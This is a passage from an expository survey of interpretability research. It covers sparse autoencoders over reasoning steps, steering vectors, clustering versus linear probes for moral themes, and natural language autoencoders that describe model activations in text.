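To check the names, a person labelled the 15 categories of one model without seeing the automatic labels. Eight labels matched, six matched partly and one did not. The person tended to name the subject matter, as in "Calculate physical properties", where the language model wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues consider the language model's names better, but they had prompted it to identify the sentences' function in the reasoning, so it would have looked for a function in any category.

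They also trained the same autoencoder from five random starts. On average, 93.3% of the directions matched a direction in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. This suggests that short lists of categories are much more stable. However, Venhoff and colleagues report that cosine similarities between different categories were consistently close to 1. If that was true of this autoencoder, almost any two directions would count as a match, and the stability test would be weak evidence. A large offset shared by all the sentence averages could cause such similarity.

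As a stronger test, Venhoff and colleagues used the categories to control a model. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed an ordinary language model towards that kind of step. They added these vectors where the ordinary model and the reasoning model differed on the next token, and used the autoencoder to choose which one to add. For reasoning models trained by trial and error with rewards, the vectors closed about 76% of the gap in maths accuracy between the two models. For those trained to imitate another model's solutions, the reported figure is 11%, although the published results for the four models trained only by imitation average about 8%.

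In two of the reward-trained pairs, choosing the category at random lowered the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, so the choice of category matters. But these vectors came from separate training on the reasoning model's text, and the same procedure might also work with arbitrary categories. Training vectors for random groups of sentences would show how much the result depends on the categories the autoencoder found.

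Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, represented each reasoning step by the model's activation at the line break after it. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 directions on steps from 500 maths problems and used GPT-5 to label each step as reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (trying another approach) or neither. The directions for reflection and backtracking lay in overlapping areas, fairly well separated from the rest.

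They then averaged the directions specific to reflection and projected the average out of the activations. Removing this direction made the model check its work less, and adding it made the model check more. In one example, the final answer stayed the same while the solution became shorter or longer. This effect is better evidence than a readable cluster because it links the direction to behaviour, but the researchers needed GPT-5's labels to decide which directions to use.

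Each reasoning step also depends on the ones before it. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) therefore encodes each step together with its earlier context, so that the features describe what the new step adds.

### Patterns that sentence clusters miss

A clear pattern in the activations may not produce clusters. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averaged the activations of OLMo-2 7B over sentences about six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Linear classifiers detected each theme almost perfectly, but the clusters from k-means and a related method hardly matched the themes. The best agreement between clusters and themes was 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clusters were also poorly separated, with silhouette scores of only 0.06 to 0.08.

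Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the themes as separate directions, but that other differences between the sentences account for more of the variation. This fits the earlier finding that k-means groups data by whatever varies most. The contrast between the classifier and clustering results is weaker than it looks, though, because each classifier only had to tell sentences about one theme from neutral ones, while clustering had to separate the six themes from each other.

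Researchers should train a classifier before concluding that a model doesn't represent a pattern. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) does this for emotions, using k-means to test whether emotion labels form separate groups and linear classifiers to test whether the information is present. The classifier check works only for patterns that researchers have already labeled.

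### Describing an activation in words

Clusters and autoencoder features both need names, and both limit the description of an activation to a fixed list. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that uses ordinary text instead. The method trains two copies of a language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

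They measure success by the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. K-means has an equivalent score. In the earlier example with six sentences, three clusters lower the squared error from 78.7 to 3.0, so they explain 96% of the variance, though real activations are far harder to summarise.

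A written description could record that a sentence is a question that expresses gratitude, without a separate category for the combination. It can also suggest what a model is about to do. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, the word that would end the next line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and steered the model using the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

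The descriptions can also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

The method describes one activation at a time and doesn't group them. To find a sentence-level pattern, a researcher would have to describe many sentences and compare the results, for instance by counting how often gratitude appears in the descriptions of requests that the model treats as polite.
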